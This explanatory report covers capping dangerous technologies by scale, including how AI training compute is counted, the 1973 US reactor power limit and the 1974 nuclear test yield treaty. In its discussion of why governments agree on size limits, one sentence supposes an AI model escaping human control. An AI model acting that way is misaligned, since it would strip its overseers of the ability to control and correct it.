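# Regulating dangerous technologies by capping their scale: precedents from nuclear weapons, pathogen research and reactor size, and what they imply for AI models

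## What it means to cap a technology's scale

A government can limit a dangerous technology by banning it outright, licensing each use, or setting safety standards that every operator must meet. It can also cap the technology's scale, which means permitting it up to a certain size and forbidding anything larger. Since the 1970s, governments have set limits on the heat a nuclear reactor may produce, the energy a test explosion may release, and the volume in which a laboratory may grow genetically engineered bacteria. Some researchers now propose a similar limit on the amount of computation used to train an AI model.

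A scale cap is a rule that forbids a technology above a stated size, output or quantity. A bridge's weight limit, for example, bars any lorry above a set weight, whatever it is carrying. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground nuclear tests with a yield (the energy the explosion releases) above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT.

A trigger threshold is also a number, but crossing it is allowed and brings extra duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks it poses to society but lets it keep growing. Writers on AI policy use "threshold" for both caps and triggers, which causes confusion. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of proposed AI agreements,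 calls a threshold "strict" if the activity above it is illegal and "regulated" if that activity needs a licence or monitoring.

Both sorts of rule usually depend on a proxy, a measurable quantity that the rule uses in place of the danger. Speed limits, for example, are meant to prevent crashes, but police enforce them by measuring speed. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that several Cold War treaties covered whole classes of missiles when the concern was the nuclear warheads some of them carried. Outsiders could observe a missile much more easily than they could check what was inside it.

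A cap on a proxy can be evaded by substitution, which means gaining the restricted capability by increasing something the cap does not count. If an airline allows each passenger one bag, passengers will bring bigger bags. Substitution also works against rules that do not limit size. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas only in projectiles, so Germany was technically within the rules when it released chlorine from canisters at the Second Battle of Ypres.

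Verification is how others check that a limit is being kept. Under SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze the number of US and Soviet missile launchers, each side relied on its own intelligence services to watch the other. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and provides for on-site inspections.

### Why regulators reach for size

Caps on size appeal partly because they can be stated as a single number. Qualitative rules leave room to argue about what the words mean, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to prefer numerical caps in treaties in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and want an international halt to the most advanced AI development. The history of arms control offers some support for their argument. Lamberth and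 Scharre conclude that complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules permitting a weapon in some circumstances, partly because adversaries can coordinate more easily on simple rules. A cap is less simple than a ban, but its limit is still clear to both sides.

Size can also often be known before any harm occurs. An engineer can tell a reactor's heat output from its design. An AI developer has to estimate the computation for a large training run in advance because it has to find and pay for the chips. Heim and Koessler count this among the main advantages of computation as a regulatory measure. They add that outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing a company's secrets, and that more computation costs more, so a rule based on it mostly affects firms that can afford to comply. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit a model's capabilities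 directly, but they settle for limiting computation because nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training.

Governments can agree on a size limit without agreeing on what might go wrong. One may fear that terrorists will misuse an AI model and another that the model will escape human control, yet both can accept the same limit. Rules that depend on forecasts of how people will use a technology have a mixed record. For example, maritime law once required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but its surfaced submarines were vulnerable to even lightly armed merchant ships.

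Regulators can also get around the forecasting problem by restricting what a weapon is designed to do. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons prohibits weapons specifically designed to blind people, without limiting a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre judge it a success so far.

A cap on size is imperfect because size is only a proxy for danger. A bridge's weight limit works well because weight is most of what breaks a bridge. Most proxies track danger less closely, and where they diverge from it, a cap forbids large things that are harmless and permits small things that are dangerous. A limit that fitted well when a treaty was signed may also fit badly ten years later, because the number stays fixed while engineers keep developing the technology.

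These errors do more harm under a cap than under a trigger threshold. A trigger that catches a harmless project makes its owner fill in forms and run some tests, while a cap stops the project altogether. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that, as a general rule, the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and final the requirement attached to it should be. By that standard, a crude proxy is a poor basis for a flat prohibition.

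Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous AI system. They would therefore set the limit low, because they think a limit set too high could end in human extinction, while one set too low would only forgo some benefits. Much of the disagreement over caps is therefore about how bad the worst outcome is and how likely, and better data on how well scale predicts danger would settle only part of it.

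### One unit, a total, or the capacity to produce

Caps differ in what they count, and this affects both what they prevent and how anyone can check them.

Some caps apply to a single unit, such as one reactor, one nuclear test or one training run. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests restricted the size of each explosion but not how many smaller ones either country could carry out. Verifying a unit cap requires measuring individual events or objects accurately enough to tell a compliant one from a violation.

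Other caps apply to a total, such as a stockpile or an arsenal. In the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted a ceiling of 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Inspectors have to count what each side has and, above all, make sure that nothing sits uncounted in a warehouse. A country under this kind of cap has a reason to make each weapon better, rather than to build more of them as it might under a unit cap.

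A cap can also apply to production capacity. Centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, are legal equipment for making reactor fuel, but a country with more of them could make bomb material faster. Limiting centrifuges therefore lengthens breakout time, the estimated time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Computer chips play a comparable role in AI, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include caps on chip production. A capacity cap takes effect before anyone has made the dangerous product, but it also restricts every peaceful use of the same machines.

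Any of these caps can be set above or below what already exists. The politics are very different in the two cases, because people have to give up plans to comply with a cap above current practice but have to destroy property to comply with one below it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the displacement of warships, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and START required each side to phase out more than four thousand warheads.

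### Training compute and how to count it

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The text is split into tokens, which are about the length of a word or slightly shorter. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

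FLOP measures an amount of work and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's rating corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

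For ordinary language models there is a handy approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many, or four, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token.

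Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The answer is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from AI training, reports that the true multiplier is typically between 5 and 8, which would put the example between about 5.3 and 8.4 × 10^24. The formula is also meant for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. For those, the parameter count in the formula should include only active parameters, the definition used in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). If the model in the example used only 10 billion of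 its 70 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would drop to 9 × 10^23, a seventh as much.

A second method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and allows an error of 30 per cent. For the example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each rated at 989 trillion operations per second and running at half that speed, would need about fifteen days. Having two methods helps with verification, because an inspector who doubts a company's account of its model can check its chips and electricity bills instead.

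A capacity cap can also back up a unit cap. Sixteen H100s at full speed reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would take nearly two years to reach 10^24. A rule against larger unmonitored clusters would therefore make a large secret training run very slow, even if nobody was watching it.

The formula doesn't determine which computation counts towards the total, so two regulators could write the same number into law and mean different things by it. Developers usually follow the main training run with post-training, which is further training to improve the model's skills or behaviour. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving this out, arguing that it usually came to around 1 per cent of the original run and that re-measuring every modified version would be impractical. The European Commission includes it when deciding whether a model falls into its highest-risk class. The Commission also generally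 includes the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data, even for samples the developer then discards.

Some researchers and campaigners, including Scher and colleagues, want governments to cap this quantity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for doing so called a "Compute Pause Button". By contrast, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using compute thresholds to trigger scrutiny but argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

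### What to ask of any cap

The text of a treaty or regulation is a poor guide to whether its cap worked. It is more useful to start with what people measured and why they chose that limit instead of one half or twice as large. The limit sometimes reflects a theory of the danger and sometimes just what was convenient to build or possible to detect. It also matters who checked compliance and whether they would have caught cheating.

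It also matters whether the cap made anyone build, test or store less than they otherwise would have. If the limit is above anything people wanted to do, everyone can comply without changing their plans. Finally, it matters whether and how the cap ended. Some caps expire on schedule, some collapse when a party withdraws, and others remain in force long after anyone has a reason to exceed them.

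## The 3,800-megawatt limit on American power reactors

In March 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) announced that it would no longer accept applications for nuclear power plants that would produce more than 3,800 megawatts of heat (MWt) per reactor. A plant of the time could turn that much heat into about 1,300 megawatts of electricity (MWe).

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that no single agency could do both jobs well. The AEC licensed plants in two steps, first a construction permit and then an operating licence. The size limit applied at the first step, before a utility started building.

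### Distance before size

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had already used reactor power in its rules to work out how far a plant should be from people. Its staff set out the method in *AEC Issues Reactor Site Criteria Guides for Public Comment* (1961). They assumed that an accident would release all of the core's radioactive noble gases, half of its iodine and similar elements, and 1 per cent of its solids into the reactor building, which would then leak 0.1 per cent of its air per day. They then calculated how far away people would have to be to stay below a set radiation dose.

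By this method, a 10-MWt reactor needed to be 0.7 miles from the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people, and a 1,500-MWt reactor, the largest in the table, needed to be 17.7 miles away. These distances were starting points, which the AEC could adjust for weather, geology or plant design. The method required larger reactors to be further from towns but set no limit on their size.

The scheme ran into problems within a few years. Utilities wanted plants near their customers, and the AEC increasingly let them rely on safety equipment instead of distance. Reactors also became larger than any listed in the table. Every distance in the table depended on the building staying almost airtight during an accident, which experts began to doubt once reactors became large.

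### Why large reactors were harder to contain

The power of new designs rose from about 600 MWe in 1965 to slightly above 1,300 MWe in 1973. At the end of 1973 the first plants of about 1,100 MWe were only starting up, so utilities were planning reactors larger than any with an operating record.

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and operators can stop the splitting quickly by inserting control rods into the core. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep producing heat as they decay. At the moment of shutdown, this decay heat is about 7 per cent of the reactor's previous output, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history of American nuclear regulation in the 1960s. That is 35 megawatts for a 500-MWt reactor and 266 megawatts for a 3,800-MWt reactor, where the heat can melt the fuel if a broken pipe has drained the cooling water.

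American commercial plants had a containment building, a shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, to trap any radioactive material that escaped. For smaller reactors, engineers were confident that the building would prevent a major release even if the core melted. Larger reactors produced more decay heat, and manufacturers did not enlarge the buildings in proportion. This reduced the margin of safety, because a building's ability to withstand heat and pressure depends partly on its volume.

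In 1966, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, reviewed two proposed plants, Dresden III in Illinois (715 MWe) and Indian Point II in New York (916 MWe). Committee members asked what would happen if a large pipe broke and the emergency cooling also failed. The molten fuel might burn through the steel vessel that held it, then through the concrete floor of the containment building and into the ground. Engineers called this the "China syndrome" because the fuel would be moving down through the earth, as if toward China. The fuel might also react with water and cause a steam explosion that broke the building open.

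Until then, the containment building would have held even if the cooling failed. In a large reactor, a cooling failure could destroy the building too, so the public's safety depended on the emergency cooling system, which was supposed to flood or spray the core with water before it melted.

The manufacturers had no proven way to deal with a melted core. General Electric added another cooling system to Dresden III to make melting less likely. Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" beneath the Indian Point reactor but did not rely on it as a main safeguard. General Electric also wanted the AEC to relax its containment requirements in return for better emergency cooling (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The AEC refused because it wanted several lines of defence that worked in different ways.

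The advisory committee approved both plants, but it also drafted a letter calling for reactors that could withstand a meltdown even without emergency cooling. The AEC's commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back, and instead set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Ergen's group reported in 1967 that a melted core would probably get through the containment building within a few hours to a few days, but judged existing emergency cooling reliable enough to prevent melting. The AEC's staff were less sure, and told the advisory committee that the test data "fall short of covering these areas adequately".

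### Safety research that lagged behind the reactors

Better data would have required experiments that the AEC was slow to carry out. Its main project was LOFT, a 50-MWt test reactor in which researchers planned to cut off the coolant and let the core melt. In 1963 the AEC hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965, but by mid-1965 it did not expect to run the meltdown test until April 1969. The test reactor would also have had only about one seventy-sixth the power of a 3,800-MWt plant.

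The advisory committee had been complaining about the research programme for years. One member told colleagues in a closed session that much of it was a "man-sized boondoggle". Members doubted that experiments with thirty grams of fuel or less could reveal much about an accident in a working reactor. Theos Thompson, a member from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the programme was about ten years out of date.

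A second group of advisers reviewed the programme in 1965 and largely agreed. They called the research useful but warned that the LOFT meltdown test would come too late to inform decisions made before the early 1970s about where to put reactors. They also advised the AEC not to rely on a single experiment to settle every question about melting fuel.

The AEC raised its safety research budget from about $24 million in 1963 to an estimated $35.4 million in 1966. It also set up an internal committee to decide which experiments mattered most, but the committee had not decided by the end of 1965. Walker attributes this partly to a lack of urgency, since officials believed the reactors already running were safe and had not yet received the flood of new applications. After the 1966 dispute, the AEC shifted its research away from molten cores and towards emergency cooling. The Atomic Industrial Forum,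 a trade group, saw no need to study extreme accidents because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

### The accident study that the AEC withheld

The AEC also had unpublished estimates of how bad an accident in a large reactor could be. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated that a worst-case accident in a 500-MWt reactor could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Congress used that study, WASH-740, when considering a law to provide government insurance for nuclear plants. In 1964 the AEC agreed to update the study ahead of a decision on whether to extend the law beyond 1967.

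Some officials expected more reassuring results, because engineers had learned a lot about reactors in seven years. But reactors had also become larger, and a larger core holds more radioactive material. Brookhaven's scientists assumed a reactor of 1,000 MWe, with roughly six times the heat output of the one in the first study. They also assumed that the core melted, the safety equipment failed and the containment building had a large hole in it. Such an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause $17 billion in damage. An early calculation gave a death toll of up to 45,000, but the scientists left out casualty figures, which they considered too uncertain and too likely to cause alarm.

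A bigger reactor could clearly do more harm, but nobody had a reliable formula for how much more, and these numbers are a poor guide. The $17 billion estimate was about two and a half times the 1957 figure, yet at a meeting in December 1964 the same team had expected the worst case to be 40 to 100 times worse than in the first study. The two studies also used different computer methods.

Estimates of the probability of such an accident were even weaker. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, was 95 per cent certain that a catastrophe would happen no more than once in 500 years of a reactor's operation. Wellock points out that with 1,000 reactors running, that could mean two major accidents a year. A second estimate, which relied heavily on expert judgement, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. The AEC's staff concluded that the estimates were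 useless.

If the AEC published the worst case, it would help opponents of nuclear power, and officials were particularly worried about the coal industry. But if it assumed that the safety equipment would work, the damage would look so small that government insurance might seem unnecessary. Industry reviewers urged the AEC not to release the results. Commissioner John Palfrey initially wanted to publish them. He objected that the AEC was treating the risk as small enough to impose on cities but too large for reactor manufacturers to bear.

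In June 1965 the AEC sent Congress a two-page letter saying that an accident could do "substantially more" damage than the 1957 study had estimated. The letter gave no figures, and Palfrey told a campaigner who asked for the new study that no new report existed. Walker thought that withholding the study cost scientists little because it contained no major technical advance, but he called the decision "inept as well as ill-advised". The AEC had discussed the results with industry while keeping them from the public.

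### How the AEC set the limit

By the early 1970s the AEC had more applications than it could handle. At the start of 1972 about 65 were waiting, covering 97 reactors, according to *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* (Davis 2019). A court had recently ordered the AEC to examine the environmental effects of plants more thoroughly, including many plants it had already reviewed. In April 1972 the AEC adopted a policy of encouraging standard designs, which its staff could review once and utilities could build many times.

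The size limit followed on 5 March 1973. The staff study behind it appears in the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) report *Programmatic Information for the Licensing of Standardized Nuclear Power Plants* (1974). The staff complained that the continual growth of plants had led to design changes and taken up a great deal of their time, because they had to review plants more closely to keep safety consistent. Growth also hindered standardisation, since manufacturers had little reason to settle on one design while each new plant tended to be larger than the last. The staff also wanted more experience of designing, building and running large plants, and the AEC would hold plants to "current levels" until they had it.

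The number 3,800 therefore came from the size of the plants that utilities were already proposing. The AEC did not derive it from an accident calculation, and did not mention melted cores or broken containment buildings when it gave its reasons. The earlier safety disputes help explain why reviewing large reactors took so much work. But experts had begun to doubt that containment would hold at plants of 715 and 916 MWe, so a limit of about 1,300 MWe could not restore that confidence. At best, it kept the problem from getting worse while engineers gained experience.

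The Atomic Energy Commission put the limit into effect through Regulatory Guide 1.49, one of a series of guides describing what its staff would accept from applicants. The first version, *Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants*, came out in May 1973. It applied only to water-cooled reactors and had no end date. It capped a plant's initial licensed power at 3,800 MWt and the "ultimate power level" that an applicant could use in its analysis at 4,100 MWt.

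In December the Atomic Energy Commission (1973) issued a revised version that covered every type of reactor. The AEC kept the limit for new applications until at least 1 January 1979 and promised two years' notice before considering anything larger. It also promised to review the operating history of large plants before raising the limit.

In the revision, the AEC also required applicants to analyse accidents at 1.02 times the licensed power, or 3,876 MWt for a plant at the limit, because instruments cannot measure a reactor's heat output exactly. When calculating the radiation doses that an accident might cause outside the site, applicants could assume up to 4,100 MWt, which allowed for spare turbine capacity as well as instrument error.

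Under the May version, a utility might have hoped to run its plant at 4,100 MWt one day. The December version ruled this out, because the AEC would treat even an analysis at 4,100 MWt as support for operating at no more than 3,800 MWt. The 2 per cent allowance for measurement error later became negotiable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, planned to exempt plants from a similar margin in its emergency-cooling rules if they could properly justify it.

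Thermal power was a better proxy for danger than electrical output because decay heat and the amount of radioactive material in the core both rise with it. Electrical output also depends on turbine efficiency, so a limit on electricity would have penalised utilities for wasting less heat. Negotiators later used thermal power to limit Iran's Arak reactor.

### A voluntary guide and a compulsory permit

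The limit appeared in a regulatory guide, and such guides carried a printed notice that "compliance with them is not required". Applicants could use other methods if those methods gave the AEC enough grounds to issue a permit. In principle, a utility could have proposed a 4,000-MWt plant and argued that it was safe.

In practice, an application for a larger reactor would have had little chance. The guide implemented the AEC's March 1973 policy statement on which plants it would accept for review. Utilities could not build without a permit, so the AEC could enforce the limit by refusing to consider an application. Compliance was also easy to verify, because applicants had to state their reactor's power at the start and an average plant then took about seven and a half years to build.

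### Whether the limit held anyone back

There is little evidence that the limit forced anyone to change a particular design. In August 1974 the AEC listed the standard designs it was reviewing or expecting, including some from General Electric, Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox. No larger design that a company had shelved or shrunk appears in the lists. According to Davis, Combustion Engineering strongly opposed freezing designs because it believed it could out-engineer Westinghouse. But it was objecting to standardisation in general, and Davis does not report that it had a larger reactor ready.

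The limit may still have stopped companies from starting work on larger reactors. If new designs had kept growing at the average pace of the previous eight years, they would have reached about 1,800 MWe by 1979. Larger reactors were technically possible, since France later built its N4 plants at 4,270 MWt. But the AEC's other standardisation rules also discouraged growth. A manufacturer that significantly changed its reactor's power had to submit the changed reactor as a second design, and could not do so until its competitors had been given a chance to submit their first designs.

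Utilities that wanted more electricity could order more reactors. Duke Power planned six at two sites, and the Tennessee Valley Authority planned four at a single site. Four reactors at the limit would together produce 15,200 MWt. The AEC welcomed this kind of substitution because repeated designs saved its staff work. Keeping each reactor within the limit also restricted how much radioactive material a single core could release, but not the total at a site.

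Reactor orders fell sharply after 1974. Few utilities wanted reactors of any size, so the limit restrained almost no one. Electricity Forum's *A new path for new nuclear plants* attributes the slump to a weak economy in the late 1970s, which reduced demand for energy and made building expensive. Utilities even stopped work on plants they had already begun. The OTA, a research office of the US Congress, gives the example of a reactor in Washington state whose owner postponed it indefinitely when it was 60 per cent complete and had cost $2.1 billion.

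The limit probably had most of its effect in 1973 and 1974, when utilities were still ordering reactors and manufacturers were settling on standard designs. After that, its effect cannot be separated from that of the lack of customers.

### What happened after 1979

The guide had still not changed by 1 January 1979, the earliest possible date for accepting larger plants. To accept them then, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC in 1975, would have had to give notice by the start of 1977. A list of the guide's versions in the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* shows no revision after December 1973. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident, and utilities with plants under construction had to pay for costly redesigns to meet new safety rules.

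Some people in the industry seem to have kept treating the limit as real. In the internet forum thread *Maximum licensable core power rating*, gmax137 recalled being told in the 1970s and 1980s that the NRC would not license anything above 3,800 or 4,000 MWt. An anonymous recollection is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the agency's guide, which stayed on the books after the earliest date on which the agency would raise the limit. The guide set no date for the limit to lapse automatically.

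Standardisation eventually came instead through a process the NRC created in 1989 for certifying a complete reactor design before any utility applied to build it (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Early site permits, standard design certifications, and combined licenses*). The NRC later approved, case by case, designs above 3,800 MWt and power increases above that level at some existing plants, while the guide was still officially in force. This would have been harder if the limit had been a binding regulation.

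The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew the guide in July 2007, 28 years after the earliest end date. In its notice, *Regulatory Guide* (2007), the NRC explained that the industry had gained substantial experience with large plants, that certification was now producing standard designs, and that no other licensing document referred to the guide. The original aims had largely been met, but the NRC did not credit the limit with meeting them.

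The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current overhaul of its rules, which President Trump ordered in May 2025, would not bring back a maximum size. In its proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the agency notes that its siting requirements for plants proposed since 1997 don't consider a reactor's size or output. It wants to divide reactors into two tiers, with less prescriptive siting requirements for the first, and leaves the entry criteria to separate guidance. It would still prefer sparsely populated sites but would allow reactors in more crowded areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it.

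Size would still affect some administrative requirements. The proposal would let owners of certain new reactors, other than large water-cooled ones, set aside less money for dismantling than the standard minimum if the designs justified a lower estimate. In a separate rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) uses plant and site characteristics to decide which environmental effects it can assess once for many reactors and which need a new study for each project.

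## The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap the size of their underground nuclear tests. Each country tested deep underground on its own territory, so the other had to estimate the size of the explosions from tremors recorded thousands of kilometres away. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, could find a reactor's planned size in the utility's application. Officials and scientists, most of them American, spent much of the next sixteen years arguing about how accurate the seismic estimates were.

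The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in Moscow on 3 July 1974. A 1963 treaty had confined tests to underground sites but set no limit on their size. The largest bomb ever tested, which the Soviet Union exploded in 1961, yielded about 50,000 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

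Both leaders had hoped to announce a broader agreement on strategic weapons, but neither could get his own government to settle on terms in time. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the leaders wanted a quick deal on testing so that the summit would look like a success. Van der Vink worked for IRIS, a consortium of university seismologists, and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. The article is a detailed history of the treaty, but it also argues for a complete test ban, and both organisations ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

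### How 75 kilotons became 150

The director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. In Moscow, Nixon proposed 100. Before the Soviets could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned overnight that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150, so Kissinger raised the American proposal to 150.

Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could readily monitor any of the three limits, so difficulty of monitoring does not explain the choice of 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine infer that the 150-kiloton limit was most likely chosen because it interfered least with the American weapons programme. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage in testing larger bombs. Large tests in Nevada had caused damage in Las Vegas, and the alternative site, Amchitka Island in Alaska, was politically awkward. American officials believed that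 the Soviet Union had tested bombs of about 3,000 kilotons under the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya and could do so again.

The treaty also left time to test larger designs before it took effect in 1976. The delay was meant to let negotiators finish a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. In the meantime, the United States tested warheads and bombs with yields two to seven times the limit, or roughly 300 to 1,050 kilotons. Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, testified in 1987 that these tests had supplied enough data to certify the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles and the B83 bomb. He assumed that the Soviets had done the same.

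President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev signed the companion treaty, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, in May 1976. It limited each peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons, and a group of simultaneous explosions to 1,500 kilotons in total. Without a matching limit, either country could have tested a large weapon and claimed it was for excavation. India had described its first nuclear test as peaceful only two years earlier. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to dig canals, create underground gas stores and fracture rock around oil deposits, and eventually carried out more than 100 of them.

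Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so both treaties tolerated one or two slight, accidental breaches a year under what became known as the "whoops" clause.

### Turning a tremor into kilotons

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. The fastest waves, called P waves, travel through the body of the earth like sound, and instruments on other continents can detect them. Seismologists measure the largest P wave in the first few seconds, correct for distance, and average the results from many stations to get a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula based on past explosions of known size:

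magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for local rock

The US government kept its values for A and B secret. If B were 0.75, for example, doubling the yield from 75 to 150 kilotons would raise the magnitude by only 0.23, and an error of 0.1 in the magnitude could make the yield estimate wrong by about a third.

The correction for local rock caused most of the trouble. The United States had built its formula from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is older and colder and transmits waves much better, so the same bomb looks bigger when it explodes there.

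American seismologists had known about this problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the real one. An error of that size would make a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of more than 560 kilotons.

The best way to find the right correction for Kazakhstan was to record explosions there whose yields both sides knew. The 1974 treaty required each country to hand over the yields of two tests at each geologically distinct site, but only after ratification. Some American senators hesitated to ratify it because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, so the data that might have reassured them did not arrive until June 1988.

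In the 1970s the US government considered its estimates of Soviet yields accurate to within a "factor of two", which allowed for random error and uncertainty about the rock. If the Soviets had carried out many tests of exactly 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of the estimates would have fallen between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half between 118 and 190.

Seismologists could do better by measuring other waves as well. Rayleigh waves run along the earth's surface, and Lg waves are trapped in its upper crust. The random errors in the three measurements are independent, so they partly cancel when seismologists combine them. If each of n methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is:

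combined factor = K^(1/√n)

For methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two, this gives:

| Methods combined | Uncertainty factor | Likely estimates for a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 75 to 300 kilotons |
| 2 | 1.6 | 94 to 240 kilotons |
| 3 | 1.5 | 100 to 225 kilotons |

Combining methods does not reduce an error that shifts all the estimates in the same direction, such as a wrong correction for the rock. The US government never formally adopted the combined approach, and officials kept telling policymakers that seismology was accurate only to within a factor of two.

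### The charge of "likely" Soviet violations

Once the limit took effect, the US Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. President Jimmy Carter's administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claim. In 1977 the office's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the formula for estimating yields needed a correction for Soviet rock. They chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because they preferred overestimating a legal test to missing an illegal one. This made false alarms likely whenever the Soviets tested near the limit.

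In the 1980s, the Reagan administration repeatedly and publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, set out the case in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984). It treated the 1977 correction as a political device for bringing Soviet tests under the limit on paper. Even with the correction, it counted 15 Soviet tests since 1978 that appeared to be substantially over 150 kilotons.

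The Heritage Foundation's best argument compared Soviet tests with each other, so it did not depend on the correction. Waves from two explosions at the same site pass through the same rock, so seismologists can compare the two reliably even if they are unsure of either yield. Soviet tests in one part of Kazakhstan after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests had been near 150 kilotons, the later ones must have been near 300. For the later ones to be legal, the Soviets must have spent almost three years testing at less than half the limit. The Heritage Foundation did not believe they had, because of Moscow's record on other treaties and because its new missiles carried warheads much larger than 150 kilotons.

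The comparison was reasonable, but the conclusion depended on a guess about Soviet behaviour. The Soviets might have had little need for tests near the limit just after a round of much larger ones. With the correction that best fitted the seismic data, only a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, and van der Vink and Paine report that all of these were within the scatter expected from random error. When analysts measured American tests in the same way, about as many appeared to breach the limit.

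Officials also described the uncertainty as if it gave the Soviets room to cheat. Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators, told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and a similar chance of measuring 600 or more. The chance of two such tests both passing as legal was below 1 in 1,600. These odds apply only to random error. An error in the correction for the rock would bias every estimate in the same direction, so the sceptics had a valid concern until someone calibrated the Soviet site.

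The two camps also disagreed about how much a small violation would matter. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the factor of two because they expected to notice repeated cheating and thought a single oversized test would gain the Soviets little. Barker argued that a test at 300 to 450 kilotons could now be useful to them, because most Soviet intercontinental missiles carried warheads of around 500 kilotons.

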